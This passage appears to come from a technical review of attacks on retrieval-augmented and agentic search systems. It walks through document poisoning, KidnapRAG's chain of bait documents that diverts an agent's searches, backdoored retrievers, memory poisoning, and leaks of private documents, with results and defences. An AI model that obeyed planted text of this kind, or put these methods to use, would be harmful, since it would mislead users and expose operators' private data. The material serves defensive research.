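The table of official values failed partly because the attack made false claims about where rules applied instead of contradicting the table's numbers. Checking answers against their citations lowered the attack success rate mainly by making the system refuse to answer. With all three defences active, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 17% of the attacked questions correctly.

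The source filter also let through some content from unlisted documents. He added a genuine amendment to the corpus but left it off the official list. The filter blocked the amendment's text chunks, but the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with three when the amendment was absent. Its wording had reached the prompt through the descriptions of entities and relations, which carry no record of the documents they came from. He found that planted claims got through the same way. An operator therefore has to check documents before building the graph, or record which documents each description came from.

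He's review also covers newer defences designed for graphs. HoG-GRAG (2026) splits a question into steps, checks each for inconsistencies and removes suspect entities and relations. Another 2026 proposal, *Write-Time Conflict Governance*, compares the dates and confidence scores of conflicting relations before adding them to the graph. However, a rule that prefers newer information could help the KEPo attack, which gives its false claim the latest date.

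Edits to trusted documents are harder to catch by checking their source. TKPA and UKPA alter pages that the operator already accepts, so a source label would mark the altered text as reliable. He's filter also checks each file's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes when the file does. The hash check can reveal changes made after the operator approved a file, but not edits made to a web page before the operator downloaded it.

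## Does an agent that searches repeatedly resist a poisoned document?

Most of the designs covered so far follow a sequence of steps that the operator fixed in advance. In agentic RAG, a language model chooses the steps while it works on the question. It reasons about what it still needs to know, writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) writes one round of this loop as:

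(rₜ, qₜ) = π(Q, hₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, Q is the user's question, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of the earlier rounds. The model uses Q and hₜ₋₁ to produce a reasoning step rₜ and a query qₜ, and the search results are added to the history. When the model stops after round T, it answers from Q and h_T. Basic RAG has only one round, and its query is Q.

Suppose one planted passage names Dana Reed, an invented person, as OpenAI's chief executive. In basic RAG, the generator must choose between this passage and the other results of a single search. An agent that detects a conflict between sources can search for Reed's appointment, find no other record of it, and answer from the sources that name Sam Altman. More searching can also reduce the planted text's share of what the model reads. If each search returns ten passages and only the first includes the planted one, that share falls from one in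 ten to one in thirty after three searches.

But as with multi-query search, each search is also a new chance to retrieve planted content, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, points out. Repeated searching therefore helps only if there is enough legitimate text to find and the agent searches for it.

### Four designs and one planted document

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared four designs on the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, with one planted document per question. Each design used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for all its language-model work.

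Basic RAG put the top ten passages into one prompt. The agentic system had one tool that searched and returned ten passages and another that fetched a single document, and it could call them any number of times.

The third design, MADAM-RAG, is a multi-agent debate. Each of the ten retrieved passages goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that passage alone. The copies then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and one more copy, the aggregator, writes the final answer. If the search returns the planted document, one copy receives it and the other nine receive other passages.

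The fourth, a recursive language model, keeps a very large text as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search and divide the text and calls itself on the pieces. Korn gave it every passage from every Wikipedia article that appeared in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages.

Korn planted two kinds of document. The first, CorruptRAG-AK, calls the correct answer outdated. The second, which Korn calls naive injection, is an encyclopaedia-style passage of 80 to 120 words that states the same false answer without copying the question or mentioning other sources.

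### Which questions count

A success rate over all questions also depends on how accurate the design is without an attack and how often the system retrieves the planted document. A design that often fails without any attack gives the attacker fewer correct answers to overturn. The plain false passages reached the top ten for only about 61.5% of questions, whereas CorruptRAG-AK's texts did so almost every time. Korn therefore also reports success on restricted sets of questions. One restriction keeps only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack, and the other keeps only those where the system retrieved the planted document. The second restriction makes no real difference for CorruptRAG-AK.

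| Design | Correct without attack | CorruptRAG-AK succeeded | Plain false passage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate (MADAM-RAG) | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Both attack columns cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack, and the last column covers only those for which the system retrieved the passage.

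The agent roughly halved CorruptRAG-AK's success rate and cut the plain passage's by more than two thirds, with no loss of accuracy. It took a median of 11.0 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for basic RAG and 79.5 for the recursive model. By Korn's rough estimates, the recursive model also cost nearly 60 times as much per question as the agent.

For an operator worried about ordinary errors in the corpus, the agent looks like the better choice. Across all 921 questions, the plain passage succeeded against the agent 11.4% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the recursive model. The recursive model reads so much that the text it read included the false passage for about 94.5% of questions.

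### Wrong answers and undecided ones

Korn counts an attack as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer and does not produce the correct one. The published figures show that these successes must include many responses that gave both answers without choosing between them. The next table breaks down the responses to all 921 questions under CorruptRAG-AK.

| Design | Correct | Undecided between answers | Wrong | No answer |
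|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 16.5% | 10.9% | 72.6% | 0.1% |
| Agentic RAG | 51.5% | 18.2% | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Debate (MADAM-RAG) | 26.8% | 52.2% | 1.5% | 19.4% |
| Recursive language model | 69.1% | 1.5% | 29.2% | 0.2% |

The debate system has an attack success rate of 51.9% on these questions, but it gave a wrong answer to only 1.5% of them. Nearly all of the attacker's successes were undecided responses. For example, when asked which shortstop has won the most Gold Gloves (a baseball fielding award), the system listed both Ozzie Smith, the correct answer, and Omar Vizquel, the attacker's answer.

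Counting only wrong answers also removes most of the gap between the agent and the recursive model. Under attack, both answered about 29% of questions wrongly, and the recursive model was right more often because it almost never gave an undecided response. It also made more mistakes without an attack (6.8% against 2.3%), so the attack added about 22 percentage points of wrong answers for the recursive model and 27 for the agent. How much an undecided response matters depends on who receives it, because a person who sees two names can check them, but a program that needs one name may take the wrong one.

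The debate system's results are weak evidence about debate in general. The system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when nothing in the corpus was poisoned. Korn's version also used a different model from the original and showed debaters each other's full answers instead of summaries. The main weakness seems to be the aggregator. In one example, seven debaters supported the correct answer and one supported the attacker's, but the aggregator still presented both answers as possible.

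### Why CorruptRAG-AK beat a plain falsehood

CorruptRAG-AK did better than the plain passage against every design. Its text might be more persuasive, or the systems might simply retrieve it more often. Korn separated the two by looking at the questions where a system had retrieved both kinds of document:

content effect = success of CorruptRAG-AK − success of the plain passage, on those questions

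retrieval effect = the gap over all questions − content effect

| Design | Gap over all questions | Content effect | Retrieval effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 50.2 points | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agentic RAG | 34.5 points | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Debate (MADAM-RAG) | 17.7 points | −1.8 | 19.5 |
| Recursive language model | 8.4 points | 8.2 | 0.2 |

In three of the four designs, most of the gap came from the content of the planted text. Once the agent had retrieved a planted document, a plain falsehood succeeded about 17% of the time, and CorruptRAG-AK about 47%. This makes sense if the agent resists by comparing sources, because CorruptRAG-AK describes the unpoisoned sources as outdated, which gives the agent a reason to ignore the majority.

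The debate system's content effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Korn suggests that debate may filter out the persuasive wording. A simpler explanation is that any contradiction, however worded, was enough to make the aggregator list both answers, since nearly all of the attacker's successes against this system were undecided responses.

The wording may not explain the whole content effect, because CorruptRAG-AK's texts were also much shorter than the plain passages and opened with the user's question, which probably ranked them higher. But a higher rank may matter little. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes tests on research agents, which run many searches before writing a report. Averaged over six combinations of software and model, the agents adopted a false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the misleading texts came first in the results and 64.5% when they came last.

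Korn also argues that the search loop amplifies persuasive language. Of the agent's wrong answers, 63% repeated one of the attack's stock terms, such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34% for basic RAG. This is weak evidence because the agent describes what it found, while basic RAG often returns only a name. The agent also gave far fewer wrong answers, so the terms appeared in about 170 of them, compared with about 227 for basic RAG.

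### Whether the extra searches helped

Korn attributes the agent's resistance to a kind of majority vote among sources, and some of the agent's responses do describe one. When asked who became chief executive of the Indian company Wipro in 2016, the agent reported that several documents named Abidali Neemuchwala and one named Rishad Premji, and it went with the majority. Basic RAG answered "Rishad Premji" to the same question.

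This doesn't show that searching again made the difference. Basic RAG also had ten passages for each question, at most one of them planted, so it could have taken the same vote. Korn doesn't report how often the agent searched more than once. The agent may have done better partly because it compared its sources in writing before answering. Limiting the same agent to one search would show how much the repetition contributes.

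The published rates suggest that any later searches did little harm. For about 355 questions, the first search missed the plain false passage, but a later search could still have found it. The attacker's answer appeared in roughly eight of the agent's responses to these questions and roughly seven of basic RAG's. Basic RAG never saw the passage, so its cases were probably ordinary mistakes.

The recursive model's result is similarly ambiguous. Its 2,600 passages may have diluted the planted text, or its method of searching and comparing them may have worked better. Dilution alone can be powerful, since attacks on basic RAG succeeded far less often after Zhang and colleagues added correct passages to the corpus. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* found that retrieving more passages raised the chance of including a poisoned one, while adding clean sources reduced its influence.

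Korn argues that dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the recursive model took in the plain false passage more often than the other designs and still resisted it. But dilution concerns how much weight a passage carries after the model takes it in, so this doesn't rule out dilution as the whole explanation. The agent resisted plain falsehoods about as well as the recursive model, probably with far fewer passages, so a large volume of text is evidently not necessary to resist that attack. Giving basic RAG the same 2,600 passages would test dilution directly, but by Korn's figures about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read in one prompt.

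The choice of questions also favoured any design that compares sources. Korn cut the 3,452 test questions in Natural Questions to 921, mostly by discarding those with no passage labelled as correct in the top ten results. Every remaining question therefore had at least one correct passage to compare with the planted one. GPT-5-mini may also have learned many of the answers during training.

All four designs used the same model, which makes the comparison fair, but the ranking might not hold with another model. One that is better at judging sources might narrow the gap between basic RAG and the rest. The attacks were also not adaptive, because Korn didn't tailor the texts to each design. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree that agentic systems resist ordinary poisoning better, but report that an attack written for the agent's search loop consistently outperforms existing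 ones. Korn's 43.8% is therefore best read as the agent's exposure to an attacker who doesn't know the system uses an agent.

### Why another looping design gained almost nothing

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler loop called IRCoT, short for interleaving retrieval with chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning). It retrieves passages, writes a response and checks whether the response contains an answer. If not, it uses the response as the next query and repeats. The table compares IRCoT with basic RAG on Natural Questions, first with the original corpus and then with five correct passages added for each question.

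| Attack and corpus | Basic RAG | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box), original | 62% | 60% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, original | 88% | 87% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box), correct passages added | 11% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, correct passages added | 50% | 39% |

IRCoT's stopping rule probably explains much of this. IRCoT stops searching as soon as its response contains an answer, which is what a planted text is written to supply. The attack therefore ends the loop in the first round, before IRCoT has done anything that basic RAG wouldn't. Unlike IRCoT, Korn's agent could also search again when its sources disagreed.

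There was also little unpoisoned text to find. The planted texts filled nearly all of the five slots in the original corpus, compared with at most one in ten in Korn's first search. When Zhang and colleagues added correct passages, IRCoT did reduce CorruptRAG-AK's success, by 11 percentage points. The gap between Korn's agent and basic RAG was 38 points, so the supply of unpoisoned text can't explain the whole difference.

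The two studies also used different models. The benchmark's GPT-4o-mini could give only a short final answer, while GPT-5-mini reasons before it responds, which gives it more opportunity to weigh conflicting passages. No experiment has varied the stopping rule, the number of planted texts and the model separately, so their relative importance is unknown. But the studies show that a loop alone offers no protection, and that something must make the agent keep searching after it has found an answer.

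### When the true answer takes more work to find

Agents often lack that reason. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that no model could know the answers from its training. They inserted one false article as the top result of the first search and let agents search and read for up to 100 rounds. Several independent articles supported the true claims, while the false ones typically appeared in only one.

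GPT-5's accuracy on the 587 questions fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The older OpenAI models o3, o1 and GPT-4o had similar drops. The agents rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. The result shows that an agent can fail to use unpoisoned evidence even when plenty is available. It doesn't show that an agent does worse than a single search, because Shah and Ozgur did not test basic RAG.

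The questions differed from Korn's, which may explain why the results look inconsistent. Most of Korn's questions had a short answer that a single Wikipedia passage could state. In the artificial internets, no single document contained the complete answer, so an agent had to piece it together from several articles, while the false article offered a ready-made wrong answer.

*DRNOISE* (2026) isolates this imbalance with 100 research tasks in which the agent had to work out the correct value from separate records, while a misleading source stated a false value directly. The agent solved 81 tasks without the false claim and only 12 with it. When the researchers replaced one of the indirect routes with a report that stated the true value, the agent solved 63. When they gave the model all the evidence at once, including the misleading source, it solved 91.

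The model could therefore usually reconcile the evidence once it was available. Most of the damage occurred because the agent searched less thoroughly after finding a direct answer, although it sometimes kept the false value even after its searches returned decisive evidence against it.

The timing of the false text also matters. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, agents that encountered misleading material just before writing up their findings adopted the false conclusion 77% to 94% of the time. At that point, little searching remains to correct the error. Requiring the agent to verify its answer before finishing can help, and stricter verification recovered much of the lost accuracy in the *DRNOISE* tests.

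## What attacks does an agent's search loop make possible?

In basic RAG, a planted document can change the answer but not the search, because the model reads nothing until the search has finished. In agentic RAG, as *SoK* describes it, the agent chooses at each step whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the history that shapes these choices, so one planted passage can affect what it searches for next, which tools it uses and when it stops.

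The loop also gives an attacker a new way to meet the retrieval condition. A planted text normally has to outrank legitimate passages that match the user's question. But if one planted text gets the agent to search for something the attacker invented, a second planted text on that subject has no legitimate passages to outrank.

### Leading the agent away from the question

Choi and colleagues built KidnapRAG around this idea. The attacker can only publish documents and observe what the system shows its users, which in several commercial services includes the agent's search queries. The attack has four steps:

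1. The attacker asks the target question and notes the agent's searches.
2. For each search, the attacker publishes bait documents that open with the search's wording. They claim that the agent must look up something else before it can answer, and they recommend a search for an invented name.
3. That search returns linking documents, which give a reason to continue and recommend another search. The chain can have up to four links.
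4. The last search returns a document that instructs the agent to output the attacker's answer.

The attacker has to tailor only the bait document to the user's question and can reuse the other documents for different questions, because each of those only has to match a query that the attacker chose.

The tests used 100 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA. The agents were ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker, which is designed for models trained to reason at length. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's phrase appeared in the final output. Choi and colleagues also ran seven earlier attacks with the same retrieval technique and number of documents. The table compares KidnapRAG with the best of the seven in each setting.

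| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% (best earlier attack: 35%) | 66% (61%) | 54% (53%) |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% (16%) | 78% (21%) | 62% (18%) |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% (4%) | 57% (18%) | 46% (8%) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% (9%) | 53% (7%) | 39% (10%) |

With Qwen2.5, KidnapRAG barely beat an older attack called Fake Completion, in which the attacker plants text falsely claiming that the agent has already finished the user's task. With the other three models, it beat Fake Completion by 14 to 57 percentage points. The paper's main table omits Fake Completion, but an appendix includes it.

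Merging all the planted content into one document cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 64% to 19% with Llama and from 51% to 6% with QwQ, which is the best evidence that the chain matters. An agent that reads a single suspicious instruction often returns to the user's question, whereas the bait changes what the agent treats as necessary to answer it. Even without the final instruction, the detour reduced the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 68% to 24% with Qwen2.5.

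The comparison with false-content attacks is less fair because the tests' targets put those attacks at a disadvantage. PoisonedRAG and *The RAG Paradox* rely on plausible false answers, but the attacker's phrase in the main tests was harmful and unrelated to the question, and a further test used a database command. An attacker who only wants an ordinary false answer may not need a chain. In Korn's experiments, a single CorruptRAG-AK document often succeeded against an agent, while KidnapRAG used five versions of every document.

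The success rates also come from the chain length that worked best in each setting. All four models are open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to divert. Hiding the agent's searches from users helped somewhat. KidnapRAG succeeded against WebThinker 23% to 38% of the time when the attacker could not see the searches, and 23% to 57% of the time when they were visible.

### A retriever that works against the agent

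*Backdoor in the Loop* shows that an attacker who supplies the retriever can misdirect an agent without planting or editing any document. The operator downloads the retriever from a public repository and uses it to search a clean corpus. The retriever works normally until a trigger, such as the word "author", appears in the question. The tested system sends the user's question to the retriever along with each new query, so the trigger stays active however the agent rephrases its search.

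The researchers trained separate retrievers to hide useful evidence, keep returning one existing document, and prolong the search. For the third attack, they estimated which passages tend to come just before an agent stops, then trained the retriever to favour passages that rarely do. The agent used a seven-billion-parameter model, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The first two attacks used the E5 retriever, and the third is shown in its most intense version.

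| Attack and dataset | Correct without trigger | Correct with trigger | Average searches: without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide evidence, HotpotQA | 42.5% | 18.3% | Not reported |
| Hide evidence, TriviaQA | 64.7% | 41.3% | Not reported |
| Repeat one document, HotpotQA | 44.6% | 19.2% | 2.2 → 3.0 |
| Repeat one document, TriviaQA | 63.5% | 42.7% | 1.6 → 2.5 |
| Prolong search, HotpotQA | 44.1% | 18.0% | 2.2 → 4.0 |
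| Prolong search, TriviaQA | 75.5% | 53.1% | 1.5 → 2.9 |

The repeated document was an article about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of the triggered questions, it was among the top three results in every search. The agent sometimes took its answer from the article. For example, when asked about the presidential helicopter, it answered "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions. An attacker could use the same method to promote a document that serves their interests, but only if the corpus already contains one.

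Users can also set off the attack by accident. On 90 ordinary HotpotQA questions that contained the trigger word "author", the system answered 43% correctly with the original retriever and 12% with the compromised one. An operator who tests only questions without the trigger would see almost no change in quality. Further training on 27,500 clean examples did not repair the retriever.

The results show that searching again does not help when the retriever itself hides the evidence. They don't show that the loop makes wrong answers more likely, because the study did not include basic RAG, and a retriever that hides evidence would harm a single search too. A system that sent only the agent's own query to the retriever might avoid some of the damage, because the agent could drop the trigger word. But if the question were about an author, the agent would probably keep the word.

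### What a longer search costs

At each step, the model usually has to process the whole history again. If every round adds 5,000 tokens, the first round processes 5,000, the second 10,000 and the third 15,000. After T rounds the total is:

total = 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + T) = 5,000 × T(T + 1) / 2

One round processes 5,000 tokens and ten rounds process 275,000, so ten times as many searches require 55 times as much processing. An operator can reduce this by caching the model's computations on earlier text, but ten rounds still add 50,000 tokens of new text. KidnapRAG's longest chain takes six searches, or 105,000 tokens on these assumptions, compared with 15,000 for a question that needs two searches.

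The retriever trained to prolong searches had a smaller effect. At its highest intensity, it increased the number of tokens in the finished transcript by 81% on HotpotQA and 87% on TriviaQA, and the time to complete a question by 80% and 126%, respectively. The token figures count the transcript once, so they understate the extra work in a system that processes it again at every round.

An attacker who only wanted to waste money would prefer to leave the answers intact, since wrong answers might alert the operator. But even the mildest version of this attack, which increased searches on HotpotQA by 16%, cut correct answers by 12 percentage points. The retriever that kept returning the cathedral article also lengthened searches, although it was not trained to do so. Many of the extra searches may come from the agent looking for evidence it cannot find.

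### Poison that stays in memory

The attacks so far end with the task, unless the agent has stored memory that carries information into later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memory, describes the cycle with two equations:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before each session, the system uses the user's request to select relevant memories from a store. After the session, it updates the store using a record of what happened, which includes the text that the agent's tools returned. A poisoned web page can therefore enter memory in one session and influence a later one, even if the agent never visits the page again.

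Agents retrieve memories much as RAG systems retrieve documents, so attackers can adapt RAG poisoning to agent memory. *AgentPoison* (2024) tunes a trigger phrase so that requests containing it map to a small, distinctive region of the embedding space. The attacker places poisoned memories or documents there, so requests with the trigger retrieve them and other requests rarely do. The attack requires no model training and outperformed four earlier methods on three agents, but it works only if the trigger appears in the user's request.

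Zhang and colleagues found that RAG-based agents remain vulnerable to poisoning, and most of the attacks in their benchmark target ordinary question answering. An attacker may therefore not need a special trigger or a method written for agents.

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can put entries into the store, but later attacks get the agent to write them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries and succeeded in injecting false memories 98.2% of the time. This matters most where several users share one memory, because one user's query can then affect another's results.

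Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested an attacker who controls only something the assistant reads, such as a web page or a code repository. The attacker puts text there that leads the assistant to store a false memory about its user. That memory can go unused for several conversations before it affects one. The assistants stored the false memories in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved one, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

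These percentages describe separate stages, so neither is the overall success rate:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If the assistant stored nearly every false memory but retrieved only half of them when it mattered, the overall rate would be about 30% to 44%. The assistant would probably retrieve a false memory about the user's general preferences more often than one about a rare topic.

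The risk also depends on what a memory system keeps. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for needing the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. Removing duplicates would defeat it. Many systems store only selected facts instead of whole transcripts, which could remove an attacker's wording. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive that selection and still match later requests.

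*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also makes poisoning easier. An operator could store and retrieve less to reduce the risk, but the agent would lose some of that benefit. The paper also found that existing defences against prompt injection give only incomplete protection. A likely reason is that a stored sentence such as "the user prefers this supplier" contains no command to detect.

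### When the agent acts on what it reads

An agent with tools may act on a wrong answer before a user can check it. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that look for security vulnerabilities and consult other researchers' write-ups to decide what to try. The agents used hybrid search over 8,651 write-ups. For each target, the team planted one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. The team counted an attack as successful if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in that write-up.

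Successful attacks led some agents to dismiss a real vulnerability and others to pursue one that did not exist. In other cases, the agent identified the right vulnerability but followed a flawed plan for testing it. A company that relied on such an agent could leave a serious flaw unfixed because the agent had reported it as harmless.

Park and colleagues argue that whether an agent accepts a false claim depends on what evidence it has against the claim. Agents rejected claims that the available source code contradicted. When the code was inconclusive, a model could still reject a claim using its own knowledge, and newer models did this more often. Agents consistently accepted claims about the runtime behavior of outside software when neither the code nor their training covered that behavior.

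Tests with 11 real vulnerabilities fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-known vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021. It accepted seven of the eight false claims about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the Redis database, because it had enough information about the software. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

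The pattern is plausible, but the team assigned the real vulnerabilities to categories based partly on whether the model accepted the claim, so near-universal acceptance in the last category is not independent evidence of the pattern. In some tests, the team also withheld correct write-ups, so the false one had no competition. This is close to a worst case, although it resembles the first days after a disclosure, when few reliable sources exist.

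Full access to tools helped in at least one case. An agent accepted a false claim about a database when researchers gave it the write-up directly. When it used the complete system, it retrieved the same write-up but also found code that contradicted the claim, and rejected it. However, none of the agents took the further steps needed to verify claims about running software, such as checking the exact version or testing its behaviour.

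### Tests on web-search and research agents

Most of these experiments used a fixed corpus, whereas a web-search agent can encounter any public page. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a benchmark that inserts one unreliable website, written by a language model, into real search results. It has 300 test cases and covers fixed search workflows, agents that call a search tool, and deep-research agents. Every system receives the same unreliable page, so differences in results reflect how the systems handle the page rather than whether they find it.

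On the open web, an attacker has difficulty predicting what an agent will retrieve, because the agent's queries vary from one run to the next. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that on many topics, including product recommendations and medical information, research agents often rely on a small and predictable set of pages that users can edit. Its attack, WARP, adds poisoned text to such pages to influence answers to a whole group of related questions. An attacker using WARP only has to predict the sources, rather than individual queries as with KidnapRAG.

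A website can also recognise an agent by the way it requests pages and show poisoned content only to the agent. A person who checks the agent's citations would then see a clean page. Other attackers hide instructions in ordinary pages. The survey cites a large study that found most instructions planted in real web pages were invisible to human readers. Operators could keep a copy of the text the agent received, since the live page may not show what influenced the answer.

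The same hidden instructions can make an agent leak private documents through its tools. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests research agents for other failures, including citing nonexistent papers and repeating false information from the web.

### Limiting the loop

The simplest control is to limit the number of searches. If each round adds 5,000 tokens, a limit of five searches caps processing at 75,000 tokens, compared with 275,000 for a limit of ten. But a limit does little against a short diversion. KidnapRAG without any linking documents needs only two searches, and it still succeeded on 51% of HotpotQA questions with Llama. A limit low enough to stop it would also block the many legitimate questions in that dataset that need at least two searches.

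A limit on searches caps the extra work an attacker can cause, but it can also leave the user with no answer instead of a slow one. In one example from *Backdoor in the Loop*, the agent named the author of *Empire of the Sun* after one search. When the trigger was added, it used all five permitted searches and reported that it had found no valid answer.

Restricting tools limits what a misled agent can do. Read-only access, for example, stopped agents from altering the code graph in the *Oracle Poisoning* experiments. An operator could also stop an agent from writing to memory while it reads untrusted pages. But permissions cannot prevent harm by omission, such as wrongly dismissing a vulnerability, because this requires no special access. For such cases, Park and colleagues recommend that the system seek more evidence or ask a person when a plan depends on a claim the agent cannot verify.

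Another option is to check the retrieved text at every round. Choi and colleagues tested several defences this way on HotpotQA. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, and RAGDefender filters out suspicious passages. The table shows KidnapRAG's success rate, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

| Agent and model | No attack | KidnapRAG, no defence | With spotlighting | With RAGDefender |
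|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | (68%) | 39% (20%) | 28% (24%) | 47% (26%) |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | (75%) | 64% (20%) | 22% (11%) | 40% (41%) |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | (71%) | 51% (35%) | 17% (57%) | 10% (67%) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | (68%) | 23% (46%) | 20% (46%) | 4% (54%) |

RAGDefender restored most of the lost accuracy with QwQ but little of it with Qwen2.5, where the attack's success rate rose. With Llama, spotlighting cut the success rate by about two thirds, but correct answers also fell, from 20% to 11%. The agent avoided the attacker's phrase more often but did not return to the user's question.

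In a separate test, OpenAI's moderation tool checked the agent's reasoning for harmful content. When the agent used ReAct and Qwen2.5, the tool flagged at least 92% of the reasoning under each of five earlier attacks but none under KidnapRAG. A request to look up another name is not harmful in itself, so a content filter has little to detect.

Comparing each new query with the user's question might work better, because KidnapRAG makes the agent search for a name unrelated to the question. Choi and colleagues suggest checking whether the agent's reasoning stays consistent between steps but did not test this. Such a check would have to allow for legitimate changes of subject. An agent asked where the head of OpenAI was born should search for "Sam Altman birthplace", although his name doesn't appear in the question. An attacker could also choose an unrelated search that looks just as reasonable.

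## How does each design leak private documents?

Most of the attacks described so far change a RAG system's answers. A system can also reveal documents that it should only use in the background, such as patient records or internal emails. The attacker is often an ordinary user who only asks questions and plants no documents. Some leaks happen without an attacker, when the system shows one user's documents to another.

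### Three routes out of basic RAG

The most direct route is data extraction, in which a user gets the generator to repeat the passages in its prompt. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a formal definition of a verbatim leak. If S is the set of sensitive texts in the corpus and y is the answer, a leak occurs when:

∃ s ∈ S such that s ⊆ y

An answer meets this definition if it contains at least one sensitive text. A medical assistant could produce such an answer by accident if it responded to a general question about radiation therapy with details from one patient's file.

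A deliberate extraction query has two parts. One names a subject, so that the retriever returns passages about it, and the other tells the model to repeat them. The attacker changes the subject each time to work through the corpus. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares six such attacks, each limited to 200 queries. If each search returns K passages, 200 queries can reveal at most 200 × K different passages, and an attack's score is the share of that maximum that it extracts. The table shows the results of two of the attacks on a corpus of emails from the energy company Enron. PoR uses new keywords to explore the corpus, while RAG-Thief builds each query from text it has already extracted.

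| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoR | 88.3% | 83.2% | 6.8% |
| RAG-Thief | 44.4% | 3.3% | 64.4% |

Most of this variation comes from whether the model follows the instruction to repeat its passages. Against GPT-5.1, RAG-Thief's searches retrieved 57.6% of the possible passages, but only 4% of its queries triggered a leak. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more. The retrieval percentages are shares of the passages the searches could have returned, not of the whole corpus. If K were five, 88.3% would be 883 passages, which could be most of a small collection or a tiny part of a large one.

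Each figure averages three designs (basic RAG, RAG with a re-ranker, and RAG with both a re-ranker and query rewriting), so the table can't show which leaks most. But the paper concludes that components which keep answers closer to the retrieved text can increase leakage. This is plausible, since a model that stays close to its sources is more likely to copy them.

Retrieval reduces an older kind of leak, in which a model reveals its training data. In *The Good and The Bad* (2024), models revealed much less personal information from that data when the prompt contained retrieved text. An operator who keeps private data in the retrieval corpus instead of the training set can also delete it later, which is very hard to do once a model has been trained on it.

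Membership inference reveals less text but can do as much harm. The attacker already has a record, or knows what it would say, and wants to learn whether it is in the corpus. If the corpus holds the files of a clinic's HIV patients, confirming that someone's record is there reveals that they have HIV. The attacker usually asks a question that only the target record could answer and checks whether the system answers correctly. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues note in *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that retrieval can worsen this risk because some answers depend on a single record.

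False alarms limit what the attacker learns. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, ten of whom are in the corpus, with a method that detects 80% of the people in the corpus and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags eight people who are in the corpus and about 50 who aren't, so a positive result is wrong about six times out of seven. A positive result is much more reliable for someone the attacker already suspects is in the corpus.

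The third route, embedding inversion, bypasses the generator. An attacker who obtains the stored vectors, for example from a stolen backup, tries to recover the passages they were computed from. The attacker can guess a text, embed it, compare the result with the stolen vector and revise the guess until the two nearly match. Short passages are the easiest to recover, because less text is packed into a vector of the same length. Because passages can be recovered this way, an operator should protect a vector database as carefully as the documents, even if it stores no readable text.

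### The nearest document may belong to someone else

Many organisations keep documents for several customers or departments, called tenants, in one corpus, even though each tenant's data should stay separate. A retriever ranks documents by relevance, regardless of who may read them. If an engineer asks about a colleague's salary, for example, the most relevant document is one the engineer should not see.

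Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a second test that each document must pass:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

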